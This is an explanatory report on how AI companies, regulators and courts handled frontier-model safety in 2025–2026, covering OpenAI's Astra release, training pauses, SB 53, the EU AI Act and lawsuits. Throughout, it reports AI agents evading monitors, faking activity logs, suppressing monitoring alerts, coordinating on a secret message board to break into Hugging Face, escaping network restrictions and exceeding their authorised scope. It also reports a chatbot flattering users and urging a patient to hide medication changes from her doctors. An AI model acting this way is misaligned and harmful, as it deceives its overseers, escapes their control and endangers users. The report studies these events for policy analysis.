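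OpenAI replied that this had happened mostly when testers told the model to hide, and that Astra was better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. But monitoring is there for cases where alignment has failed, and a misaligned model would have reason to hide without being told to. OpenAI still released Astra and promised further research.

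OpenAI did restrict the release. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems, was to follow. Accounts that seemed risky got a version that refused more requests. In its launch posts, OpenAI didn't say what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, who had made the final decision or whether the board had reviewed it.

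### What the safeguards cost

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might also slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might have to review an action before the model continued, but for businesses using Astra through the API, the task would stop. Long tasks are the most likely to be interrupted. If a monitor wrongly stopped one action in 1,000, an agent that took 1,000 actions would have a 63% chance of being interrupted at least once.

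The clearest burden of OpenAI's new safety monitoring was the extra computing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new classifiers check every token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) and aim to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. They add roughly 20% to the computing required, so a company with a fixed number of chips would have about 17% less for training. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, and it also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools.

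OpenAI accepted this large cost (C in the adoption condition) even though it brought customers little added value. The cost may fall, since Anthropic made its weapons classifiers far cheaper to run within a year.

According to Constantin, nobody was running the monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI says its later tests suggest that the safeguards already on its commercial products would have prevented the break-in. If so, researchers had already developed adequate safeguards, but the company used them only on its products and not in a risky internal experiment. Safety checks that apply only when a model is about to be sold don't cover such experiments.

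### Commitments and competition

A company that commits to pausing development stands to lose the most when its rivals continue. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of the Preparedness Framework, and dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

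A serious argument for the change is that if the more careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take its customers and build the dangerous system anyway. But in the race model, risk is greatest when competition is close, so Anthropic withdrew the promise in the situation where it would have mattered most. Rivals that hold back now have less reason to expect Anthropic to do the same.

A more recent model supports the worry about close competition. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), a Chinese article about the AI companies' safety teams, summarises a 2026 paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. In the paper's model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay fixed, spreading them over more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, companies keep racing even when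 they expect the outcome to be bad on balance, because the winner takes everything. Like the earlier race model, this is a theory about incentives and doesn't measure how often companies have weakened their rules.

OpenAI has a clause that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. The full text is stricter than the summary that drew the criticism. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

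Some invented figures illustrate the reasoning behind the clause. Suppose a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack from 1% to 5%. If OpenAI then weakened its own safeguards, the chance might rise only to 5.5%, because most attackers would already be using the rival's model. OpenAI could call that increase insignificant. But if the attack would cause $200 billion of damage, the increase would cost the world an average of $1 billion a year.

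The requirement to stay safer than the rival also offers limited protection. Two companies with the same clause couldn't keep lowering their standards in response to each other, since each would have to remain safer than the other. But a third company without the clause could lead both to lower their standards to just above its own. The clause therefore ties OpenAI's minimum standard to that of the least careful developer with a sufficiently capable model.

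OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its posts about Astra. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, alongside a separate document about its legal duties. But the clause comes from the April 2025 text, and OpenAI could change it in the rewrite announced in August.

### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that companies will slow down comes from the same year. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some for Astra, for two weeks while it improved its network controls and monitoring. It then resumed smaller projects but held back larger reinforcement learning runs. The biggest restarted on 28 August, though OpenAI kept some smaller experiments on hold.

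Anthropic slowed down too. In its August post about its models' break-ins at other organisations, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a model bypassed network restrictions during training and reached the internet. This pause covered its most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, and describes a new control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for any research task in which a model acts as an agent.

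In September, Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within scope a few weeks earlier, so an improvement in one version evidently doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

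By then OpenAI had added safety requirements earlier in development. A model now has no live internet access during training, and it needs a safety review before employees can use it and another before release to customers. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. It also says its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open how often the group sees them.

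OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how outside assessors began working inside the company in November.

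The two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, were real delays, but short compared with the months a company spends developing a model. Astra went on sale four weeks after OpenAI first suspected it was Critical. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the company gave up a planned launch with no deadline for its tests to come out well.

### Findings or incidents?

A company that halts a release because of a test result is basing the decision on research, while one that halts a release after a public disaster may be protecting its reputation. The decisions of 2026 involved both test results and reputation.

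| OpenAI's decision | Test results | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause | None cited as the reason | Hugging Face break-in |
| Partial pause of work on Astra | Critical cyber capability not ruled out | Hugging Face break-in a few weeks earlier |
| 11-day pause | None cited as the reason | Model reached the internet during training |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its authorised scope | Both earlier incidents |

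The two full training pauses followed incidents. Test results were the immediate reason for the Astra and GPT-6.1 decisions, but OpenAI had already suffered a very public failure. Nobody can tell whether it would have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the same results in June. The framework had existed since 2023, so written rules alone were not enough to produce such decisions. However, the rules could only trigger such a decision once a model crossed a threshold, and OpenAI's earlier models had not reached Critical.

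The most plausible explanation is that the incidents gave the findings more weight. In the adoption condition, the Hugging Face break-in raised OpenAI's estimates of how likely such harm was and how much of it the company would bear through lost trust and legal trouble. The break-in was a reason to be careful with every model, but it was the tests that showed which models were dangerous and gave OpenAI grounds to release Astra and hold back its successor. Without the tests, OpenAI would have had to slow down every release or guess which models were safe.

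Research also affects which incidents companies discover. According to The Insider, OpenAI says that a monitoring model caught the September escape. Monitoring didn't cover all such work before July, so the same event might have gone unnoticed then and had no effect on training. Incidents also inform research, as when OpenAI turned the Hugging Face break-in into a test for Astra.

### How internal researchers gain and lose influence

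Written rules still depend on people who can get a decision-maker's attention, and OpenAI changed its arrangements for this in 2026. According to 苗, in February it dissolved the Mission Alignment team it had formed in September 2024, after the Superalignment team ended, and moved the six members to research and product teams. Johannes Heidecke, who ran the safety systems team, left in July, the sixth senior safety figure to leave in two years. Joshua Achiam, who led Mission Alignment, left around the same time after nine years at the company.

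Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, then put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the former head of alignment, who became vice-president for research and safety. Chen said he wanted safety staff to take part earlier and more directly in important decisions about models, products and releases. He also acknowledged that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, and that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever.

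There is a good case for the new structure. A safety researcher who learns about a model shortly before launch can only object, and by then changes are expensive. One who works with the people training the model can help prevent problems by proposing a different reward signal months earlier. But the move also brings safety researchers closer to people whose success depends on finishing models, which makes it harder for them to deliver bad news than it would be for an independent team. 苗 doubts that reporting lines matter much, arguing that because product teams bring in revenue and safety teams spend it, safety staff are consulted but don't make the decisions.

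Interviews with people in similar jobs give some idea of what raises their influence. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 people in 2023. The interviewees came from 13 companies and knew how their employers set priorities for responsible AI. Ten were scientists or engineers, two worked on products and four were managers or executives. Their employers included banks, entertainment companies and small software firms.

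Every participant said that fear of bad publicity was a major motive. Praise rarely had much effect. Six participants found it useful to keep a list of other companies' failures, and one said that pointing to these had been the most effective thing they did. A harm that has already happened to a competitor is harder to dismiss as speculation than one a researcher says is possible.

Fear of publicity could also discourage openness about responsible AI work. One company kept its efforts out of sight because it worried that journalists would criticise them. Others feared even weak lawsuits because a court might force them to hand over embarrassing documents, which gives them a reason to stop researchers from writing down what they find. One participant had heard that outside consultants could push through changes more easily than employees could.

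Popular generative AI gave more people a reason to care about its harms, but it increased enthusiasm for the technology even more. One participant said that responsible AI had gained attention but, on balance, not power, because the business had gained more momentum. Responsible AI tended to lose when it competed with other priorities for time and staff, even though most companies weren't hostile to the work.

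Wang and colleagues also summarise a study by Ali and colleagues (2023), which found three obstacles inside technology companies. Product launches took precedence over other concerns, ethical problems were hard to express in numbers, and frequent reorganisations scattered what teams had learned. OpenAI's testers faced the first two when testing the flattering GPT-4o update. The third is a reason to be cautious about the 2026 reorganisation, even if its aim is sensible.

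These interviews are only indirect evidence about alignment. Wang and colleagues mainly studied fairness and bias, found participants through personal networks and social media, and asked about efforts that had succeeded. Their results describe what practitioners believed had worked, but managers may have agreed for other reasons. Still, their finding that visible failures matter fits OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 and 2026.

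### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson, who helped build OpenAI's formal process, resigned in autumn 2026 and said the process wasn't enough. In three and a half years at the company, he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He was also the lead writer of Astra's system card, according to the newsletter thezvi, which reproduces much of his essay.

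Robinson thinks that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that new rules won't help much without a change of culture. He wants them to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough planning and layers of protection that an ordinary human mistake can't lead to disaster. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience making planes or reactors safe. He also wants new science to ensure that more capable models behave well when nobody is watching. He says no amount of engineering can replace it, because researchers don't yet know how to align such models.

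His account deserves weight because he helped write the rules he considers inadequate. The Hugging Face incident supports his point about layers, since a misjudgement about one model's abilities left it unmonitored. He says the need is new, because today's systems are far more dangerous than those of six months earlier. He doesn't claim that OpenAI's earlier practices were always reckless.

In its published position, OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its September post on safety cases takes aviation and nuclear power as models but argues that AI can't yet match their rigour. In a November post, OpenAI said that sandboxing, or isolating a model from other systems, is not enough by itself and that several layers must work together. These changes to procedure don't answer the critic's complaint about who works at the company and how they think. Achiam, speaking for himself, called the criticism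 substantive and agreed that AI companies had not adopted enough from other safety professions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general went further in a November lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" defended the company's long-standing practice of releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them. He argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company learned this through that practice. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, agrees that some lessons come only from experience. But he objects to companies releasing products with flaws they already know about when this only gets the product out earlier and doesn't help them learn faster.

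Astra is a difficult case for both of them because it is harder to monitor. OpenAI found the problem before launch, without needing customers to discover it. But its tests mostly involved telling the model to hide, and only wider use could show how often it would hide without being told. Much of that evidence would have to come from the same monitors that Astra can sometimes evade.

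## How law, liability and outside testing make research count

OpenAI wrote the rules for releasing Astra, tested the model and then judged whether it had passed. Lawmakers, courts and outside testers can influence a decision like this without persuading anyone at the company, because they can leave the company worse off if it ignores a finding.

A fine adds a term to the adoption condition:

u + s × Δp × H + q × F > C

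F is the fine for leaving out a safety measure, and q is the probability that the company has to pay it. In the earlier example, a company turned down a $40 million measure because it stood to gain only $10 million. The expected fine, qF, would have to exceed $30 million to change that decision. Lawsuits mainly raise s, the company's share of the harm. Outside testers change what the company and everyone else believe about the risk.

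### Laws that require tests and disclosure

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring safeguards. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. The strictest are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers have to test these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

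A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, hold back a model that exceeds it and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary and Meta declined, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

From August 2026, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. A company with revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million. In the example above, the safety measure would be worth adopting if the chance of paying that fine were more than 10%.

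California relies more on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about the results.

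With each new model, they have to publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight. The law would not have required OpenAI to test for flattery.

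The law makes a company's own promises binding, but it doesn't specify which safeguards the company needs or how safe a model must be. If a company's framework requires extra protection after a certain test result, the company now breaks the law by ignoring that result. It can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. One such fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. In the running example, even if a company were certain to pay one fine for not adopting the measure, adopting it would still cost $29 million more than it saved. Several violations would cost more, but bad publicity would probably hurt a large developer more than the fine.

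SB 53 also protects some researchers. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a serious danger to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, so directors would be more likely to hear about a danger in time to act. But a researcher who studies emotional reliance probably wouldn't qualify. A contractor wouldn't either, because legislators removed contractors from the bill late in the process, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

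New York and Illinois have followed California with laws that the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as also built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed its version as SB 315.

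### The first disputes over SB 53

A month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as High for cyberattacks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law. The group said OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place.

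OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. But it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

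So whether the law required a safeguard depended on something nobody could reliably measure. A better test of long-range autonomy would have settled much of the argument. The dispute also shows why a company might prefer vague language in a framework it can be fined for breaking. The attorney general's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different gap. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident, three of which involve actual injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke deception.

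In August a state official told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That reading is debatable, because an outside investigation later that month found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking, not of deception. The state's emergency office said the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

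In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the break-in. He has an interest in saying so, but the audits would have let outsiders inspect OpenAI's safety practices whether or not any single incident met a legal definition. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 at the time and has since called for strengthening SB 53.

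### How research becomes evidence in court

Liability doesn't need a new law. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the notation of the adoption condition, that is

C < Δp × H

The company in the example fails this test because it refused to spend $40 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm. If victims recovered their losses more than 40% of the time (s above the break-even point of 0.4), adopting the measure would save the company money. Courts rarely put numbers on these quantities, but research provides evidence on both sides of the inequality. A study that finds a danger shows that the company could foresee the harm, and a safeguard that works shows that the company could have prevented it.

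A wrongful death suit from October 2026 relies heavily on the second point. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February after coming off her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up the schedule for reducing her dose and urged her to keep it from her doctors. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains how their lawyers use the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The lawyers argue in the complaint that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed".

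The lawyers present the copyright rule as proof that C was low. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the two rules have different effects, because a firm ban on discussing prescriptions would block many useful answers as well as dangerous ones. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. It hadn't yet replied in court when the suit was reported, and nobody has proved the allegations.

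A lack of research can also count against a company. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it shipped the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. In Georgetown Law's brief on the episode, four former US government technologists ask what OpenAI's internal research and messages showed about the risk before launch, what score a model needed for release, and what the company did when testers or alignment researchers reported a problem. A plaintiff's lawyer would request documents covering much the same points.

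A company that knew about a danger may still avoid liability if the court blames the user. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in 2025 and produced chat logs in which they say ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The company also described his use as unforeseeable. If a court accepts that, s could fall to zero. But a company can't easily call a use unforeseeable when its own researchers have studied it, and OpenAI had been studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT since at least 2024.

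Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and users, filed three more suits against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. At least eight states are also suing the company over harm from its chatbot.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building an AI accountability programme by February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He opened a formal investigation of the break-in in September, and at the end of that month the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for more information.

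CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both kinds of claim are much older than SB 53. Bonta called the break-in one of 80 known incidents and argued that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping the test environment. His office considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

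Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Either remedy could matter far more than a $1 million fine. Giving up the profits would remove the company's reward for skipping a precaution, and an order to change its practices would mean the company no longer decides whether to take one.

Much of the evidence in California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes from the company itself. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the suit cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. It also cites a later OpenAI research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found,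 and pointed to its detailed reports on the incident as a sign that it takes misalignment seriously.

Other authorities are still gathering facts. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies in the first official US enforcement action on rogue agents. Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, have also asked OpenAI for information about the break-in.

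### Does liability discourage companies from studying harm?

A company may avoid research whose findings could be used against it in court. Suppose a product will cause $100 million of harm unless its maker spends $30 million on a fix, and a study that would reveal the problem costs $2 million (all figures here are invented). Victims recover 10% of their losses if the company never ran the study, and 60% if it knew about the problem and did nothing.

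| What the company does | Cost to the company | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't study the problem | $10 million | $100 million |
| Studies it and leaves it | $62 million | $100 million |
| Studies it and fixes it | $32 million | None |

The company saves $22 million by staying ignorant. Raising the penalty for ignoring known dangers would make no difference, because a company that never looks doesn't know about any. But if courts treat failure to test as negligence in itself, studying and fixing the problem becomes the cheapest choice once victims of an untested product recover more than 32% of their losses.

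Direct evidence of this effect is limited because studies that companies decide not to run leave little trace. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons to avoid researching or publicising findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. Some of Wang, Datta and Dickerson's interviewees described a fear of lawsuits, which fits this argument. California's suit against OpenAI now gives companies a concrete example, since it quotes two of OpenAI's own disclosures against the company. If the court gives OpenAI no credit for publishing them, other developers will have a reason to publish less.

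Lawsuits can also lead to more research. Strauss and colleagues treat them as early warnings that show which harms from deployed AI most need study. The researchers note that drug makers, carmakers and airlines face independent testing and compulsory disclosure, while AI developers face no equivalent.

A company can break California law by failing to assess the risks its companion chatbot poses to children, even if nobody is hurt. Newsom signed the law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that a company whose companion chatbot is open to children must document a risk assessment before offering a new or substantially changed version. The company must also document measures that reasonably reduce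 the dangers to children it finds.

Adam's Law goes further than SB 53 by requiring particular safeguards. Children must get usage reminders, similar to the break reminders OpenAI's researchers proposed in 2024. The default limit for a child is one hour at a time and two hours a day, which a parent can change. A company that judges success by time spent chatting would be very unlikely to choose that default. The law had not taken effect by early October.

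Another remedy is a legal safe harbour, which would protect companies that share data with outside researchers. SB 53 contains a modest version, since it keeps incident reports and internal risk assessments out of public records. A broad safe harbour could also protect a company that found a danger and did nothing about it. A narrower one that covered only studying and sharing data, and left the company liable for failing to respond, would keep more of the incentive to fix the problem.

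### What outside testers can see and do

The best-known outside investigation of an AI company began because OpenAI let two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face break-in. Their report revealed that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack, which is more detail than most company press releases would have given.

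OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. Mission Local reports that they could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and repaired them. The investigators therefore gave a good account of what the agents did but wrote little about the people responsible for them. Finding out whether anyone at OpenAI ignored a warning would have to wait for the attorney general, who can demand documents that the company would rather not share.

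Government institutes have similar limits when they depend on companies' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, by agreement with their developers, and publishes some of the results, but it can't order a developer to delay a launch. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and act on what they find.

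In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to more continuous outside testing, by evaluators who work inside the company. OpenAI's first assessors started in November. Such evaluators could notice when the company decides not to run a test, which no system card would mention. But they depend on the company for access, and the commitments don't give them the legal power to stop a release. Their influence will depend largely on whether they can publish criticism without the company's approval.

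The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September requires even less. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to "robust internal controls". It is voluntary, so F is zero. It could still matter indirectly, because California accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety, and breaking another signed promise would give the next prosecutor more material.

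### Which mechanisms can bind a company

The table ranks these mechanisms by how well they could hold a company to a research finding that it would prefer to ignore.

| Mechanism | Can it stop a release? | What if the company refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, the Commission can order withdrawal | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Yes, if the state wins and the judge orders it | Contempt of court |
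| Private lawsuits | Rarely | Damages, if victims prove their case |
| SB 53 | Only if the company's own framework does | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Outside testers | No, if access is voluntary | They can publish, within agreed limits |
| White House accord | No | Nothing under the accord itself |

The ranking is by legal power, and the strongest powers are also the least proven. The Commission's powers are only a few months old, and California's suit has barely begun. The outside testers rank low, but a court can act on a danger only after somebody has found it, and the testers have already supplied much of what the public and other authorities know about the Hugging Face break-in.

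One objection to relying on law is that the companies help to write it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. According to the California State Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed assessments of internal use from public view. Even the original penalty would have covered only a third of the missing $30 million in the example, but the narrower incident categories made it easier for events like the Hugging Face break-in to fall outside the law.

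California also has a financial interest in the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times, an August report put the state's AI-related venture capital in 2026 at $366 billion, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and budget projections show the money helping to turn a state deficit into a surplus. The pool of experts is small too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists contributors who have since moved to Anthropic, to OpenAI and to the state office that receives incident reports. None of this proves that anyone gave biased advice, and the state did sue OpenAI. SB 53 also exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties, so it is hard to describe as a barrier that large companies built against new rivals.

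A second worry is that companies will comply only on paper. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that developers must file regular summaries of internal risk even when nothing has changed, and warns that this could become a formality unless the state analyses what it receives. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. *Trust but Verify* defends the law as a way to collect evidence while policymakers are still unsure what to require. But it accepts that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

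Federal law may also override state laws. President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A voluntary national agreement would be a poor substitute for duties that a state can enforce.

Finally, models change faster than legal definitions. The Reason Foundation argues that a fixed computing threshold will miss powerful new models that developers train more efficiently. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer could match a model at California's threshold today with a quarter of the computing in two years, and avoid the law. From January 2027 a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Frameworks that companies write themselves are easier to keep current, but also easier to adjust to suit a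 model the company already wants to sell.

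## Whether the research changes what companies would have done anyway

Laws and lawsuits can make a company do something it would otherwise have skipped. It is harder to tell whether alignment research does. A company can adopt a sound finding and end up no safer than it would have been without it, either because it would have paid for the same work itself or because it uses the extra safety to release a more dangerous product sooner.

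### Two equilibria

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that safety effort tends to return to levels set by two equilibria. It was posted in September 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate which careers and donations do the most good.

Safety research has commercial benefits, so a company funds it until another dollar spent on safety would earn no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. A researcher who does work the company would have funded anyway has almost no effect.

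On the other account, safety effort depends on how worried people are. Visible failures alarm companies, governments and the public, who demand more safety effort. That effort prevents failures, so people relax and the effort falls again. The cycle works like a thermostat that can react late or overshoot. On this account, the break-in at Hugging Face happened because OpenAI's safety effort didn't keep up with its models' growing abilities.

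Reactions to the break-in fit this account fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. *AI #179 Part 2*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and that one of them cited the incident as a reason. It is too early to see the other half of the cycle, in which effort falls because failures have stopped. On this account, safety effort also responds only to failures that people can see, so it could fall while the danger grew if models learned to hide their misbehaviour.

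### When outside work replaces the company's own

Suppose a company wants $20 million of safety work and outsiders supply $5 million of an exact substitute. The company then spends only $15 million, so the total is still $20 million. This frees $5 million, which the forum post's author expects the company to spend mostly on racing faster. A published result similarly saves money for every company that would have paid for it. The author thinks this side effect is minor because safety budgets are small.

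Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds this kind of substitution into an economic model. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. Both the provider and the businesses can pay for safety training, and their contributions add up:

effective data = k + (n + 1)^ρ

Here k is the number of training examples a business collects, n is the number the provider collects, and ρ discounts the provider's examples because they are less relevant to that business. If ρ = 0.5, the provider's 9,999 examples count as 100, and a business that wants the equivalent of 1,000 collects 900 itself. If the provider collects 39,999, they count as 200, and the business collects 800.

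Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest too little in safety, because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it creates. Donated work doesn't necessarily correct this, since the provider can cut its own spending in response. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum raises investment, although a strict one reduces profits and might drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as bad advice, but not catastrophes.

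Outside research can still raise the total if it isn't an exact substitute for the company's own, or if it changes how much safety the company wants. The table uses invented figures to show what $5 million of outside work might do in the example.

| What the outside work does | Company spends | Total safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces work the company had planned | $15 million | $20 million |
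| Studies a problem the company would never fund | $20 million | $25 million |
| Reveals an unknown risk, so the company wants $30 million of its own work | $30 million | $35 million |
| Halves the cost of the company's safety work | $20 million | $45 million at the old prices |

In the last row, the company might respond by cutting its budget to $12 million, which would still buy what used to cost $24 million.

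Outside research can also help by producing a result sooner or by doing the work better. If a company would have found the same result two months later, the outside work adds two months of safety. The forum post also accepts that people who care about preventing a catastrophe may do the work better than people who only want good test scores. The second group might train a model until its problems stop showing, and so make it deceptive.

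No one seems to have directly measured how much outside safety funding displaces company spending. The UK's Alignment Project would be a good case to study. The companies that contributed to it could disclose what they spent on the topics the grants covered, both before and after the grants.

### Safer systems, used more

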